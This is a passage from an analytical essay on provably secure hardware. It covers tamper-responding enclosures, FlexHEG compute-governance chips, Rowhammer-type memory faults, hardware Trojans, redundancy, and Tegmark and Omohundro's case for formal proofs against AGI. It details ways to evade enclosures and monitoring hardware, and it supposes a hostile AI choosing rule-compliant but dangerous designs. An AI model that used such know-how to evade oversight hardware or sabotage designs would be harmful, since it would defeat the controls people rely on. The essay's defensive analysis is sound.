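Narrower holes are harder to detect. A 0.4-millimetre hole centred on a gap cuts halfway into the tracks on both sides. A wall measuring 10 by 8 centimetres contains about 20 metres of track, so the hole raises the total resistance by only about 1 part in 50,000. Warming the copper by about 0.005 °C would have the same effect, so measuring only the total resistance would not distinguish the hole from a slight warming. The designer could compare the resistances of neighbouring tracks that warm up together, or cover the gaps with a second layer of tracks.

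An attacker can X-ray a device without making a hole in it, but imaging requires a minimum dose. A count of $N$ photons varies randomly by about $\sqrt{N}$, so an attacker who wants to see a feature that absorbs 1% of the rays needs roughly 10,000 photons for each point in the image. A designer could calculate the dose and prove that a detector would register it. But the detector would have to be in the beam, and an attacker who knew the design would aim around it.

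The second inequality limits the speed of the attack. If detection and erasure take one millisecond each and the key is 5 centimetres behind the wall, both finish before anything slower than 25 metres per second can reach the key. A drill advances far more slowly than that. A bullet is much faster, but hitting the memory with one doesn't let the attacker read it. The dangerous case is a fast attack that destroys the erasing circuit and leaves the memory intact, so the designer also has to prove that the memory loses its contents if the erasing circuit fails.

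### IBM's secure coprocessor

The IBM 4758, a card that plugged into a computer, went on sale in 1997. It could run other companies' programs while protecting their keys from everyone nearby, including the computer's owner. IBM sought certification at Level 4, the highest level of the US standard FIPS 140-1. Smith and Austel explain that this level required secrets to become unavailable in all foreseeable physical attacks, and required formal methods for the software. "Foreseeable" is a weaker requirement than Tegmark and Omohundro's "physically possible", because it depends on what the evaluators can think of.

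Smith and Austel modelled the device as a state machine. The device's software had four layers, from the permanent start-up code to the customer's application. The state included each layer's owner, code, condition and secrets, along with any hardware failures and whether anyone had tampered with the device. Commands, failures, tampering and ordinary operation could change the state. They expressed their security goals in this model and used the ACL2 theorem prover to work on the proofs.

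One goal was to stop lower-privileged software from ever reading the secrets of the layers beneath it. IBM enforced this with a counter, called a ratchet, that software could raise but only a restart could reset to zero. Each layer raised the ratchet before starting the next, and the hardware denied access to layer $N$'s secrets once the count exceeded $N$. A malicious operating system in layer 2 therefore could not read layer 1's keys, whatever instructions it ran.

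The model did not describe the membrane. Smith and Austel wrote that their analysis "simply assumes that the physical tamper response works", so the membrane's effectiveness is one of the physical assumptions in $P$.

Even with that assumption, Smith and Austel found tampering difficult to define. They could not define a tampered device as one that has lost its secrets, because a software bug might have let someone copy the secrets out before the tampering and restore them later. They could specify only that tampering empties the secret memory at that moment. After that, the device could do anything, because the attacker might have rebuilt the hardware. They therefore had to add a permanent record of tampering to the model's state and limit many of their claims to untampered devices. The model was also too abstract to cover badly formatted commands, so the team analysed the code for those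 separately.

An independent laboratory tested the physical defences, and in November 1998 the device earned the world's first Level 4 certificate, as Smith, Perez and colleagues recount in *Validating a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor*. The formal work supported the claim that the software would protect the secrets if the tamper response worked, and the laboratory's tests supported the claim that the tamper response did work. The evaluators graded the software and the physical defences separately. Cryptsoft's *Certificate 117* shows that in 2000 a sister model earned Level 4 for its state machine and software but only Level 3 for physical security, and therefore Level 3 overall.

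According to IBM (1998), the Level 4 certificate covered only the device's hardware and start-up software, and application developers had to seek validation for their own programs. Researchers at Cambridge later extracted a key from a 4758 through application software that IBM supplied, without having to defeat the membrane or the certified start-up code.

### The three models applied to FlexHEG

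*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar combination for AI chips. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), based on Davidad's concept, would let a state or company prove how it uses its chips without revealing its AI models. For example, it could prove that it had trained no model with more than an agreed amount of computing. The hardware could also block forbidden work, which would make it a provable contract.

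The device model $D$ has three main parts:

- The guarantee processor is a small computer that checks whether the AI chip's work follows the rules.
- The secure enclosure surrounds both chips and responds to tampering.
- The interlock sits on the data path, so that everything entering or leaving the AI chip passes through it.

Petrie and Aarne discuss several ways to build each part, but a designer would still have to choose one and describe it formally.

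Petrie and Aarne consider the covert and overt attackers described earlier, along with outsiders and rogue employees who want to steal AI models. Their threat models don't limit these attackers' time, energy or equipment, so they don't yet define an adversary class $A$ for which anyone could prove a security bound.

Their required and forbidden outcomes are a list of 25 design goals. Twelve of these concern cost, convenience or timing, such as compatibility with cooling systems and readiness for large-scale deployment by 2027. Some of the others could become formal requirements with little change, such as the goal that the device accepts an update if and only if enough of the right parties have approved it. "Resistance to invasive attacks" would first need a definition of the attacks and the required resistance. "No intentional security flaws" concerns the designers' motives, which are not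 part of any model of the device.

### What designers could prove

The update rule is a good candidate for proof. Petrie and Aarne provide a short program that accepts an update once $k$ different authorised parties have signed it. A designer could prove that the program never accepts a file with fewer valid signatures. But an attacker could still reinstall an old version with a known flaw, because its signatures remain valid. The specification also has to require that version numbers never go down. Petrie and Aarne require this protection in the guarantee processor, but the short program does not contain it.

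Designers could also prove that a group of chips counts its operations correctly. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a running total, A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000. Petrie and Aarne's interlocks instead keep a separate count for every chip. When interlock $i$ receives data along with the sender's counts $M$, it updates its own count for each chip $j$ to the larger of the two:

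$$L_i(j) \leftarrow \max\big(L_i(j),\, M(j)\big)$$

Chip A then has 2,000 operations recorded for itself and 1,000 for B, a correct total of 3,000. If every message carries complete counts, one can prove, message by message, that a chip's total is never less than the number of operations that could have influenced the data on the chip.

This proof would assume that each interlock has an accurate record of how much work its own chip has done, and that no data reach the chip by another route. Data from outside the system are a further problem, because they could conceal the results of earlier training. Petrie and Aarne suggest having auditors vouch for such data or delaying them, possibly for months.

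The guarantee processor could also check the AI chip's answers by recalculating a random sample. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be powerful enough to repeat about 1/192 of the work of one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If each block of work has that chance of being checked and the AI chip can't predict which blocks will be, then the chance of falsifying 1,000 blocks without detection is

$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{192}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.5\%.$$

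This bound holds however the attacker chooses the blocks. But it requires a much more powerful guarantee processor than the small ones that Athalye verified, so its hardware would probably be harder to verify.

Overall, the division between proof and testing might look like this:

| Part | What designers could prove | What they would have to test or inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee processor | Its logic and programs follow the rules, and its timing reveals no secrets | Its resistance to voltage disturbances and power measurements |
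| Interlock | It encrypts outgoing data and combines the counts correctly | Data have no other way in or out |
| Secure enclosure | The decision circuit triggers whenever a reading crosses its limit | Every attack causes such a reading, and the response works in time |

Aarne and Petrie (2025) make a similar distinction in *Part III* of their series. They consider software and the processor's logical design particularly suitable for verification, but describe physical defences as "much less amenable to formal verification". They think existing tamper protection may be inadequate for important treaties, and would prefer countries to design a new enclosure together and justify every choice to one another. Rival blocs could also each build an enclosure and nest them, so that an attacker would have to defeat both.

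### Why an AI chip is harder to enclose

The guard device only checks signatures and seals commands, so it needs little power and its designers can enclose it on every side. An AI chip can produce 1,200 watts of heat, which its enclosure has to let out. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing air through metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path to the inside, and using radio waves to detect changes in the foam's shape. Alternatively, liquid could circulate inside a sealed enclosure and pass its heat to a second liquid at the wall. Each opening or pipe gives an attacker another way in, for which the designer needs another lower bound. The evidence for radio sensing is limited, because the tests of the prototype that Petrie and Aarne cite used only metal probes.

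Erasing the keys may not be enough either. Unlike a guard device, which cannot start the synthesiser without its key, an AI chip without its keys can still do arithmetic if an attacker replaces the missing software. Petrie and Aarne note that one rogue employee could leak software that unlocked every stolen chip, so they discuss ways to destroy the chip. Capacitors could send a damaging voltage through it, or a small electrical pulse could ignite a thin layer of reactive material on its surface. The chip could also contain thousands or millions of antifuses, tiny connections that a high voltage closes permanently, and be designed to stop working once they closed. Engineers could add the capacitors to existing products, but antifuses have to be part of the chip's original design.

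When Petrie and Aarne wrote, four devices from IBM and Private Machines held the highest rating under the FIPS 140 standard. Nobody had publicly broken these devices, but their makers had published little about how the defences worked. Petrie and Aarne still thought that states could probably defeat the best enclosures, but they could not estimate the cost per device.

Testing alone cannot establish the tiny failure probabilities that cryptographers are used to. If evaluators attack 100 devices and all of them respond correctly, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3%, because $0.97^{100}$ is about 5%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, they would have to attack about three million devices and see every one respond correctly. Either result would apply only to the kinds of attack they tried.

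Petrie and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could justifiably trust such protection to be flawless before it has been widely used. They expect early versions to need occasional physical inspections, which would require a register of who owns each device and where it is.

### Encryption, traffic recording and guards

Some of the components have advanced since the FlexHEG reports appeared in April 2025. At that time, Nvidia's early-access system for encrypting data during AI work covered only a single server. According to VentureBeat, the Vera Rubin NVL72, which Nvidia announced in January 2026, encrypts every connection between its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. An interlock needs this kind of encryption, but encryption does not replace an enclosure. Researchers have repeatedly defeated commercial trusted hardware when they had physical access to it.

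An existing FlexHEG prototype measures a chip's power use in fine detail. Power readings are hard to falsify without altering the hardware and can help identify the kind of work a chip is doing, but they don't protect the chip from intruders. A talk at the security conference BSides Las Vegas (2025) addressed this lack of protection. Its summary warns that existing methods, including tamper-evident enclosures, have limitations against adversaries with unlimited time to study and alter the hardware.

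Other researchers have moved the protection away from the chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) mentions work by Happel on tamper-proof enclosures for AI chips, but proposes recording the data entering and leaving a whole group of chips. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system that could in principle use off-the-shelf parts with existing AI hardware. The system relies on guards, access controls and inspections to ensure that the equipment is installed and wired correctly.

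This effectively makes the building the enclosure. A building is easier to cool and repair than a sealed chip, and people can start guarding it immediately. But it depends on human guards, whom Tegmark and Omohundro considered too easy to corrupt. Guarding the building may therefore suit a treaty between states better than a defence against a hostile AGI.

### The cost of false alarms

Petrie and Aarne want false alarms to be infrequent but don't specify a rate. Suppose that 100,000 AI chips have their own enclosures, and that each enclosure triggers by mistake once in 10,000 years of operation on average. The number of chips lost each year is then

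$$100{,}000 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} = 10.$$

If a chip costs \$30,000, this is \$300,000 a year, or 0.01% of the chips' total value. Ordinary faults would be far more common than false alarms. Petrie and Aarne report that Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 chips had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and that hardware problems caused most of the unexpected ones. If 300 were hardware faults, each chip had about one fault every eight years, more than a thousand times the assumed rate of false alarms. Technicians can repair or restart many faulty machines, but they can't open a sealed enclosure without setting off its tamper response.

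Keeping false alarms this rare makes attacks harder to detect. A sensor that takes 1,000 readings a second will take about $3 \times 10^{14}$ in 10,000 years. If the noise is normally distributed and the readings are independent, the alarm limit has to be nearly eight standard deviations from the usual value to avoid more than one false alarm in that time. An attack that causes a smaller disturbance will usually go undetected.

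The designer could instead require three consecutive readings outside the limit. The limit could then drop to about 4.2 standard deviations with the same rate of false alarms, so the device would detect weaker disturbances. But detection would take about three milliseconds instead of one. Erasure would take another millisecond, so the enclosure in the earlier example would be safe only against attacks slower than 12.5 metres per second, half the previous speed.

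The average also does not show the risk of many false alarms at once, which could happen if an earthquake or a cooling failure pushed thousands of devices past their limits. Larger enclosures create a similar problem. If every enclosure held 72 chips and had the same rate of false alarms, the average loss would still be ten chips a year, but 72 chips would be lost at once about every seven years.

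### Setting off the response on purpose

Attackers can also trigger the response deliberately. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that destructive elements could be used to deny service, which means stopping people from using equipment without gaining control of it. Someone who wanted to halt vaccine production might only have to heat a guard device until it erased its key.

Anyone who can reach a guard device can also smash it, so the tamper response adds a new danger only if triggering it is cheaper, easier to hide or possible from farther away than smashing the device. Petrie and colleagues would therefore keep the tamper response completely separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely by taking over that processor. The designer would also have to consider the building's other systems. If an attacker hacked the cooling system and overheated 100,000 chips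 until they destroyed themselves, the loss at \$30,000 each would be \$3 billion.

For this reason, states might hesitate to install such hardware. Petrie and Aarne warn that a country involved in the design could add a hidden means of sabotaging its rivals' chips. Davidad therefore requires that the owner be able to trust the hardware to stop working only under openly disclosed policies. This liveness requirement is hard to reconcile with a device that must destroy itself whenever it detects an attack.

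A graduated response would reduce the conflict. The guard device could shut down temporarily when it became too hot, and erase its key only if the temperature kept rising or something broke the mesh. The authority could install a new key after an inspection, so a false alarm would delay the laboratory's work without destroying the device. Tegmark and Omohundro also suggest that some devices should destroy dangerous chemicals or biological materials if they detect an intruder. Nobody could reverse that after a false alarm, so it would make sense only for materials whose theft would be worse than their loss.

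For each stage, the designer would have to prove that an attacker can't exploit the delay before the next one. A device that waits to see whether the temperature keeps rising must still be able to erase its key at the highest temperature it might reach while waiting.

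## When the built device differs from its model

A valid proof about the guard device may still fail to protect the device that is actually built. The model may leave out a physical effect, the factory may have built something other than the design, or the designer may have searched for a design that follows every engineering rule but still fails. Omitted effects are well documented in computer memory. Researchers proved theorems about how to protect it, and others then measured effects that the theorems had left out.

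### Rowhammer and the defences with proofs

Most computers keep their working data in DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), which stores each bit as electric charge on a tiny capacitor. The capacitors form a grid. To read any of them, the chip activates a whole row, which connects that row's capacitors to wires running down the columns. The charge slowly leaks, so the chip normally refreshes every row once every 64 milliseconds.

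In Rowhammer, activating one memory row many times between refreshes flips bits in nearby rows. In an ordinary model of a processor, memory changes only when a program writes to it, so a proof based on that model rules these flips out. *MOAT* (2024) explains that attackers can use them on real machines to gain privileges or read secret data. The Rowhammer threshold, the smallest number of activations that flips a bit, fell from 139,000 in 2014 to 4,800 in 2020 because smaller cells leak more.

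Several defences came with proofs. One is START, from *Scalable and Configurable Tracking for Any Rowhammer Threshold* (2023), which counts each row's activations and refreshes the neighbouring rows in time. The paper proves that, for a threshold of $T$, START acts when a row reaches $T/2$ activations and again after every further $T/2$. It acts at half the threshold because the counters are reset every 64 milliseconds. A row could receive almost $T/2$ activations just before a reset and almost $T/2$ just after it without the total reaching $T$.

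*Randomized Line-to-Row Mapping for Low-Overhead Rowhammer Mitigations* (2023) sets out the security of three other defences. AQUA moves a busy row into quarantine, SRS moves rows to random places, and BlockHammer limits how fast programs can activate a row. All three guarantees depend on the same assumption:

$$\text{a bit flips} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{some row received more than } T \text{ activations within 64 ms}$$

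The paper defines $T$ as the minimum over all attack patterns, including future ones. This makes the assumption very hard to refute, but nobody can measure a minimum that includes untried patterns. Whoever installs the defence has to choose a value for $T$ based on tests of known patterns.

### RowPress and ColumnDisturb

Counting activations ignores how long each one lasts. Yağlıkçı, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *RowPress*, tested 164 DRAM chips from the three major manufacturers and found that keeping a row open for longer also disturbs its neighbours. Far fewer activations are then enough to flip a bit. The last column of this table applies their average reductions to a chip with a threshold of 4,800, as an illustration:

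| Time the row stays open | Average reduction in activations needed | Activations needed if the threshold was 4,800 |
|---|---|---|
| 36 nanoseconds (ordinary Rowhammer) | None | 4,800 |
| 7.8 microseconds | 17.6 times | About 270 |
| 70.2 microseconds (the longest the standard allows) | 159.4 times | About 30 |

In extreme cases, with a row open for 30 milliseconds, a single activation flipped a bit.

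If an engineer set START for a threshold of 4,800, it would first act at 2,400 activations, long after the damage was done. The theorem would still be true, because START would act at 2,400. The engineer could lower $T$ to 30, but if one activation can flip a bit, no defence that counts activations can act in time.

Yağlıkçı and colleagues confirmed the problem on a real computer whose memory had built-in Rowhammer protection. An ordinary program caused bit flips with RowPress, while conventional Rowhammer caused none. Fewer than 0.013% of the cells that RowPress affected were also vulnerable to Rowhammer, so mapping weak cells with Rowhammer tests would have missed nearly all of the cells RowPress affects. Their repair limits how long a row can stay open and lowers the threshold to match. It slowed one existing defence by a further 3.6% on average and did not slow another.

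The industry already knew that long openings cause trouble. Micron had mentioned the effect under another name in two earlier patents, but the defences' proofs omitted it. A designer who relies on a physical assumption should therefore check it with the part's manufacturer as well as in the research.

Two years later, *ColumnDisturb* (Yüksel, Olgun and colleagues, 2025) reported an effect that spreads through the column wires instead of between adjacent rows. Activating one row disturbed cells in up to 3,072 rows, many of them far away. The effect appeared in DRAM from all three major manufacturers and in four chips of high-bandwidth memory, the kind AI processors use.

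By default, START refreshes only the rows next to a busy one, so it doesn't protect against ColumnDisturb, which can affect a cell a thousand rows away. Keeping a separate count for each row is also the wrong measure, because the disturbance travels along a wire that many rows share.

For now, ordinary refreshing prevents most of the damage. Yüksel and colleagues saw bits flip within the 64-millisecond refresh window in only one memory module, and the fastest flips took 63.6 milliseconds. But bits in newer chips flipped up to five times sooner than in older ones, so the remaining margin may soon disappear. Refreshing all the memory more often would solve the problem but reduce a computer's throughput by 42.1% and raise its energy use by 67.5%. Refreshing only the vulnerable rows would avoid roughly 70% of the lost throughput and extra energy use.

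Researchers now state more carefully which effects their defences cover. *Loaded Dice* (2026) presents a Rowhammer defence and places RowPress and ColumnDisturb outside its main threat model, while *ColumnKeeper* (2026) proposes defences against ColumnDisturb. A designer who needs protection against all three effects has to show that the defences work together. *Loaded Dice* adds that Rowhammer defences can create timing channels and allow denial of service, so a measure that keeps data intact may invalidate a proof of secrecy.

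### Modelling the physics or checking the data

Omohundro thinks only AI and formal methods can solve Rowhammer. He proposes a formal electrodynamic model of the effect and a provable description of every memory access pattern that triggers it. AI would then rewrite programs so that they provably avoid those patterns. He proposed this a year before ColumnDisturb was discovered. A model based on the research published by then would have covered disturbance between neighbouring rows but not along columns. A model derived from the physics of the whole chip might have predicted ColumnDisturb, but nobody had one, and Yüksel and colleagues still call for research into what causes it.

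The guard device can avoid most of this trouble. It runs one fixed program, so an attacker who can only send it messages has little control over how it uses its memory. Its working data might also fit in static memory, which holds each bit in a loop of transistors and needs no refreshing. AI chips can't rely on static memory alone because they need far more memory.

Another approach is to check the data for changes, whatever their cause. The formula $t = am + b$, which the guard device can use to authenticate a command, could also protect a block of memory $m$. If the processor stores a fresh secret pair $a$ and $b$ on its own chip for each block, an altered block passes the check with probability at most $1/p$, whether Rowhammer, a cosmic ray or some undiscovered effect altered it. The designer then has to trust only the small memory that holds the pairs. But the check can't restore lost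 data, so an attacker who can flip bits could still stop the device.

### Is this the machine in the proof?

Andrew Dickson, the critic who doubted that anyone could prove DNA harmless, argues that even with a perfect model, someone would still have to show that the built device matches it. A DNA synthesiser might come with a computer-checked proof that it cannot make anything harmful, but the buyer would still need to know that the proof describes the machine in the room, down to its transistors and wires. Dickson concludes that proofs about physical systems will require intensive and continuous inspection. He doubts that AI companies would allow this, and warns that giving inspectors so much access would create new security risks.

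Software is easier to identify than hardware. A buyer can calculate a program's hash, a short number that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the program, and compare it with the published value. The hardware designer Andrew Huang explains in bunnie studios' *Why Open Hardware on Its Own Doesn’t Solve the Trust Problem* that nobody can be sure how a computer is built without disturbing it, so inspection and use happen at different times, and someone can tamper with the machine in between. Checking a hash also depends on hardware, because a malicious chip could report the correct value for an altered program.

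The worst case is a hardware Trojan, a malicious change to a chip during design or manufacture. Many Trojans stay inactive until triggered. In the guard device, for example, a Trojan might skip the signature check whenever an order contained one particular 64-bit number. An engineer who tested a billion random orders every second for a year would have a 0.2% chance of finding it.

Most companies that design chips pay another company, called a foundry, to manufacture them, which creates an opportunity for tampering. An outsider might alter the layout file on its way to the foundry, or a single employee might alter it there. The designer's own copy would stay the same, so every proof about it would still hold, even though the manufactured chip would be different.

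### Comparing chips with their design files

Inspectors can look for such changes by photographing a finished chip under an electron microscope and comparing the images with the layout file. A layout consists mostly of standard cells, which are small blocks of transistors, such as AND gates, that the designer takes from the foundry's library. In 2023 Puschner and colleagues published images of four chips with progressively smaller features and a test in which six cells per chip differed from the design. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with a new method that compares the positions of the vias, the vertical connections inside each cell.

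| Manufacturing process | Found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Found by the new method | False alarms with the new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nanometres | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nanometres | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | Over 5,000 |
| 40 nanometres | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nanometres | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

A person has to examine every false alarm, so a few dozen are acceptable but 5,000 are a serious burden. Most of the false alarms at 65 nanometres came from bright spots in the images that the software wrongly identified as vias. The older method worked well on these images, so Dorschel and colleagues recommend using both methods.

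Finding all 24 replaced cells does not show that the method would catch a careful attacker, because nobody had chosen the replacements to be hard to spot. Dorschel and colleagues therefore searched the four libraries for the replacements such an attacker would choose. They found pairs of cells with different functions but identical patterns of vias, five at 28 nanometres and one each at 40 and 90. At 65 nanometres the closest pair was nearly identical. In most of the closest pairs, one cell gives the opposite output to the other. Sharper images of the same kind would not distinguish identical patterns, and the new method missed nearly all swaps between such cells.

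To show what this could do, Dorschel and colleagues altered layouts of the Ibex processor without manufacturing them. Swapping two or three cells was enough to make the processor give every program the highest privileges. Ibex is also one of the processors in the hardware security modules that Athalye verified. His proofs concern the circuit description, so they would remain valid for that description even if someone swapped cells in the chip at the foundry.

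Even this study assumes that an attacker can only replace one cell with another from the same library. A foundry could also alter a transistor's behaviour by changing its impurities, without changing its visible shape. Special imaging can reveal some of these changes, but imaging a whole chip this way is expensive. Dorschel and colleagues accept that no practical defence would work against an attacker who could do anything during manufacture.

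Another drawback of this kind of electron microscopy is that preparing the chip destroys it, so inspectors can examine only a sample. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) warns that a foundry might put a Trojan into just part of a batch. Suppose 100 chips in a batch of 10,000 contain one. If inspectors destroy 100 chips chosen at random, they have a 36% chance of missing every altered chip, and they would have to destroy about 300 to bring that below 5%. If only one chip is altered, a sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including it. Sampling therefore gives the guard device little protection against a targeted attack.

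### Chips built to be inspected

Designing chips to be transparent to inspectors, one of Tegmark and Omohundro's challenge problems, can have little effect on their size, timing and power use. At 28 nanometres, Dorschel and colleagues told the design software not to use nine types of cell that each looked identical to another. The chip grew by 0.013%, and its timing and power use changed by less than 0.05%. An attacker could still insert one of the banned cells, but it would no longer resemble anything in the design. Dorschel and colleagues also ask foundries to create libraries in which all cells look clearly different.

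The guard device could also use an older manufacturing process with larger features, since its work is light enough for a slow chip and the smallest features in this study were the hardest to tell apart. An AI chip needs a far more advanced process than any of the four in the study, and Dorschel and colleagues expect features to become harder to tell apart as they shrink.

Designers can also try to leave no room for a Trojan in a chip's layout. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, four teams totalling 23 designers hardened layouts for a 7-nanometre process while three experts tried to insert Trojans. Even the best-optimised layouts had weaknesses the attackers could exploit, so a chip with a hardened layout still needs to be inspected.

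Inspecting every chip requires a method that leaves it working. Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, uses infrared light, which passes through silicon, and a slightly modified digital camera to photograph a chip from behind. The images don't show individual transistors, but they limit how much extra circuitry could go unnoticed. A self-test then checks the details that are too small to see in the images. A Trojan that could recognise the self-test and fake the right answers would need extra circuitry, which the images should reveal.

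According to bunnie studios' *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates*, makers of security chips offer users no way to inspect their products, so a buyer cannot tell a genuine chip from a fake. For this reason, bunnie Huang built his own password device around a more expensive reconfigurable chip. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) proposes publishing the chip's design, using images to check each chip against it, and deriving the chip's secret key from a physically unclonable function (PUF).

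This combination would answer much of Dickson's question. Inspectors could examine a guard device, record its PUF fingerprint, and seal it in a tamper-responding enclosure. They could later recognise it without taking it apart again, which would reduce the need for continuous inspection. Dickson is right, however, that a proof alone is not enough. Anyone can check a proof on a laptop, but everyone who relies on the device must also trust the inspectors or send their own.

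### Rules that assume an honest designer

Dickson's broadest objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the world. He argues that they can at best guarantee something about a rough approximation of an AI system's behaviour over a short period. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to check the logic of its landing computer, but the proof did not cover a defective transistor, let alone the whole landing. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk in Mars missions.

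Omohundro replied that engineers already do much better than rough approximations over short periods. The world has about five million bridges, some centuries old, and collapses are rare enough to make the news. Bridge engineers have precise rules, equations and tables of material properties, and they know when these apply. He wants to translate all of this into a formal language such as Lean. An AI could then design a bridge and also prove, as a theorem, that it follows the rules.

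Another participant answered that the rules work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to collapse could search for a design that satisfied every rule but failed in a way the rules didn't cover. The participant didn't expect this to be difficult, and doubted that the rules were even precise enough for anyone to prove that a design followed them.

The designer's intentions matter even when a design provably follows the rules. Suppose one in a million permitted designs is dangerous. An honest engineer with no preference for the dangerous ones will choose one about once in a million bridges. A hostile AI that can examine ten million permitted designs and recognise a dangerous one will almost certainly find one, and a proof that its design followed the rules would still be correct.

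In his reply, Omohundro largely accepted this and agreed that today's engineering practices would probably not withstand powerful adversaries. To defend against them, he wanted proofs that cover a whole class of adversaries, with a computer ruling out one region of possibilities after another. He still saw value in checking compliance, because a certificate that anyone can verify removes the need to trust an expert who may be incompetent or corrupt. Such checks would catch a builder who falsely claimed to have followed the rules, which is more common than secretly designing a bridge to fall.

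Omohundro also argued from Gödel's completeness theorem that every safe system has a proof of its safety. But the theorem covers only statements that hold in every situation the axioms allow. If the axioms for DRAM don't mention column wires, the theorem can't supply facts about them.

The exchange also matters for the guard device, because Tegmark and Omohundro would let an untrusted AI design such hardware. This can be safe in the digital layers. Athalye's definition compares everything on the device's wires with an ideal device, so a malicious designer could not complete the proof for a design that leaks information through signal timing. Below the gates, engineers rely on the foundry's design rules, and the evidence for those rules comes from chips whose designers wanted them to work. A hostile designer might find a layout that obeys every rule but misbehaves at an unusual voltage. One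 precaution is to let the AI write only the circuit description and have a simple, trusted program produce the layout from it, which would leave the AI far fewer choices to exploit.

In 2024 a container ship lost power and struck the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, which collapsed, killing six people. Later in the discussion, Omohundro presented this as the kind of failure that provable engineering could prevent. A commenter replied that a safe voyage also requires managers who don't remove safety features, shipyards that build what the engineers designed, and crews that follow the manuals. A proof about the design doesn't ensure any of these, and the commenter thought they fail more often than the design does. Omohundro agreed that this is true today, but he expects robots to do much of the work eventually, with formal rules for every stage from raw materials to maintenance. Inspectors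 would then have to establish that the records described the actual ship, which is the same problem Dickson raised.

### Redundancy

The ship's backup generator kept the electrical systems running after the blackout but did not power the propulsion, so it could not stop the ship from drifting. Redundancy helps only if the spare part does the job that matters and does not fail for the same reason as the main part.

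Suppose that a synthesiser starts only with seals from three of five guard devices, so an unauthorised order runs only if at least three of them fail. If each fails independently with probability 0.01, the risk is

$$10 \times 0.01^3 \times 0.99^2 + 5 \times 0.01^4 \times 0.99 + 0.01^5 \approx 0.00001,$$

or about 1 in 100,000. Now suppose there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that all five share a flaw that makes them fail together. This would be the case if about a tenth of each device's failures had a common cause. The total risk is then about 100 times higher, and better or more numerous devices hardly reduce it:

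| Arrangement | Risk from independent failures | Total risk with the shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Five devices that each fail 1 time in 100; three must fail | About 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 990 |
| Five devices that each fail 1 time in 1,000; three must fail | About 1 in 100 million | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Nine devices that each fail 1 time in 100; five must fail | About 1 in 80 million | About 1 in 1,000 |

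Comparing the devices' answers would not reveal a flaw that all the devices share, because they would all give the same wrong answer. If the devices are identical, they also share any weakness that an attacker discovers.

The usual remedy is to make the devices different, and the benefit depends on how they differ. If five foundries each made one device, Trojans from any one or two of them would not be enough to start the synthesiser. Buying memory from several manufacturers would protect against one factory's mistake, but not against RowPress or ColumnDisturb, which affect chips from all three major manufacturers. Mixing DRAM with static memory would help more, because the two store bits in different ways. Five independently designed devices would still share any error in the specification, so a designer should put the most effort into checking the specification.

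The synthesiser also has to count the seals, and a single circuit might do this. If that circuit has a 1 in 10,000 chance of accepting too few, the risk is already ten times the 1 in 100,000 that the five devices were supposed to achieve.

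## Is proof the only adequate protection?

Inspections, tests and spare devices all lower the risk that a guard device fails. Tegmark and Omohundro nevertheless argued in 2023 that provable safety is probably the only way to avoid existential risk from AGI. Their argument has four steps:

1. A computer has a finite number of states. By Gödel's completeness theorem, if one of its safety properties has no proof, there must be a way to violate that property.
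2. A sufficiently powerful AGI may well find that way.
3. If the AGI is malicious, or a malicious person controls it, it will exploit what it has found.
4. Humanity therefore needs technology for which a safety proof exists.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that proof is the only absolutely trustworthy information. A system could be safe without a written proof, but people would then have to rely on beliefs and evidence, which an adversary can manipulate. Tegmark and Omohundro think proof could justify enormous spending. World output was about \$105 trillion in 2023, and they ask whether human survival is worth \$1 trillion or \$50 trillion.

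### What follows from Gödel's theorem

Kurt Gödel proved the completeness theorem in 1929. It concerns first-order logic, the standard logic for statements about "every" or "some" object. An interpretation of a set of axioms is any situation, real or imaginary, in which all the axioms are true. (Logicians call this a model, but a designer's model of a device corresponds to the axioms.) By Gödel's theorem, a statement $\varphi$ that is true in every interpretation of the axioms $T$ has a proof from $T$. Turned around, this means that

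$$\text{no proof of } \varphi \text{ from } T \;\Rightarrow\; \varphi \text{ is false in some interpretation of } T.$$

That interpretation need not be the actual device. Suppose the axioms for a guard device guarantee that its circuit works correctly between 3.0 and 3.6 volts, but don't limit the voltage. Nobody can then prove that unsigned orders never run, because the axioms also fit an imaginary device that receives 5 volts and skips the signature check. The real device may contain a regulator that always holds the voltage at 3.3. If so, the description was incomplete, and adding an axiom about the regulator may make the proof possible without any change to the device.

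The argument does hold when a machine has finitely many states and the axioms list all of them, along with every possible move between them. Such axioms settle every safety property, so any that lacks a proof is false. Showing this doesn't require Gödel's theorem. A computer can start from the machine's initial state, add every state that the machine can reach in one step, and repeat until no new states appear. The final list is a proof of safety if it contains no forbidden state; otherwise, the path to the forbidden state is an attack.

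This works for a digital model of the guard device. The built device also has a temperature, a supply voltage and a case that someone might drill into, so a complete list would have to include everything physical that an attacker could change.

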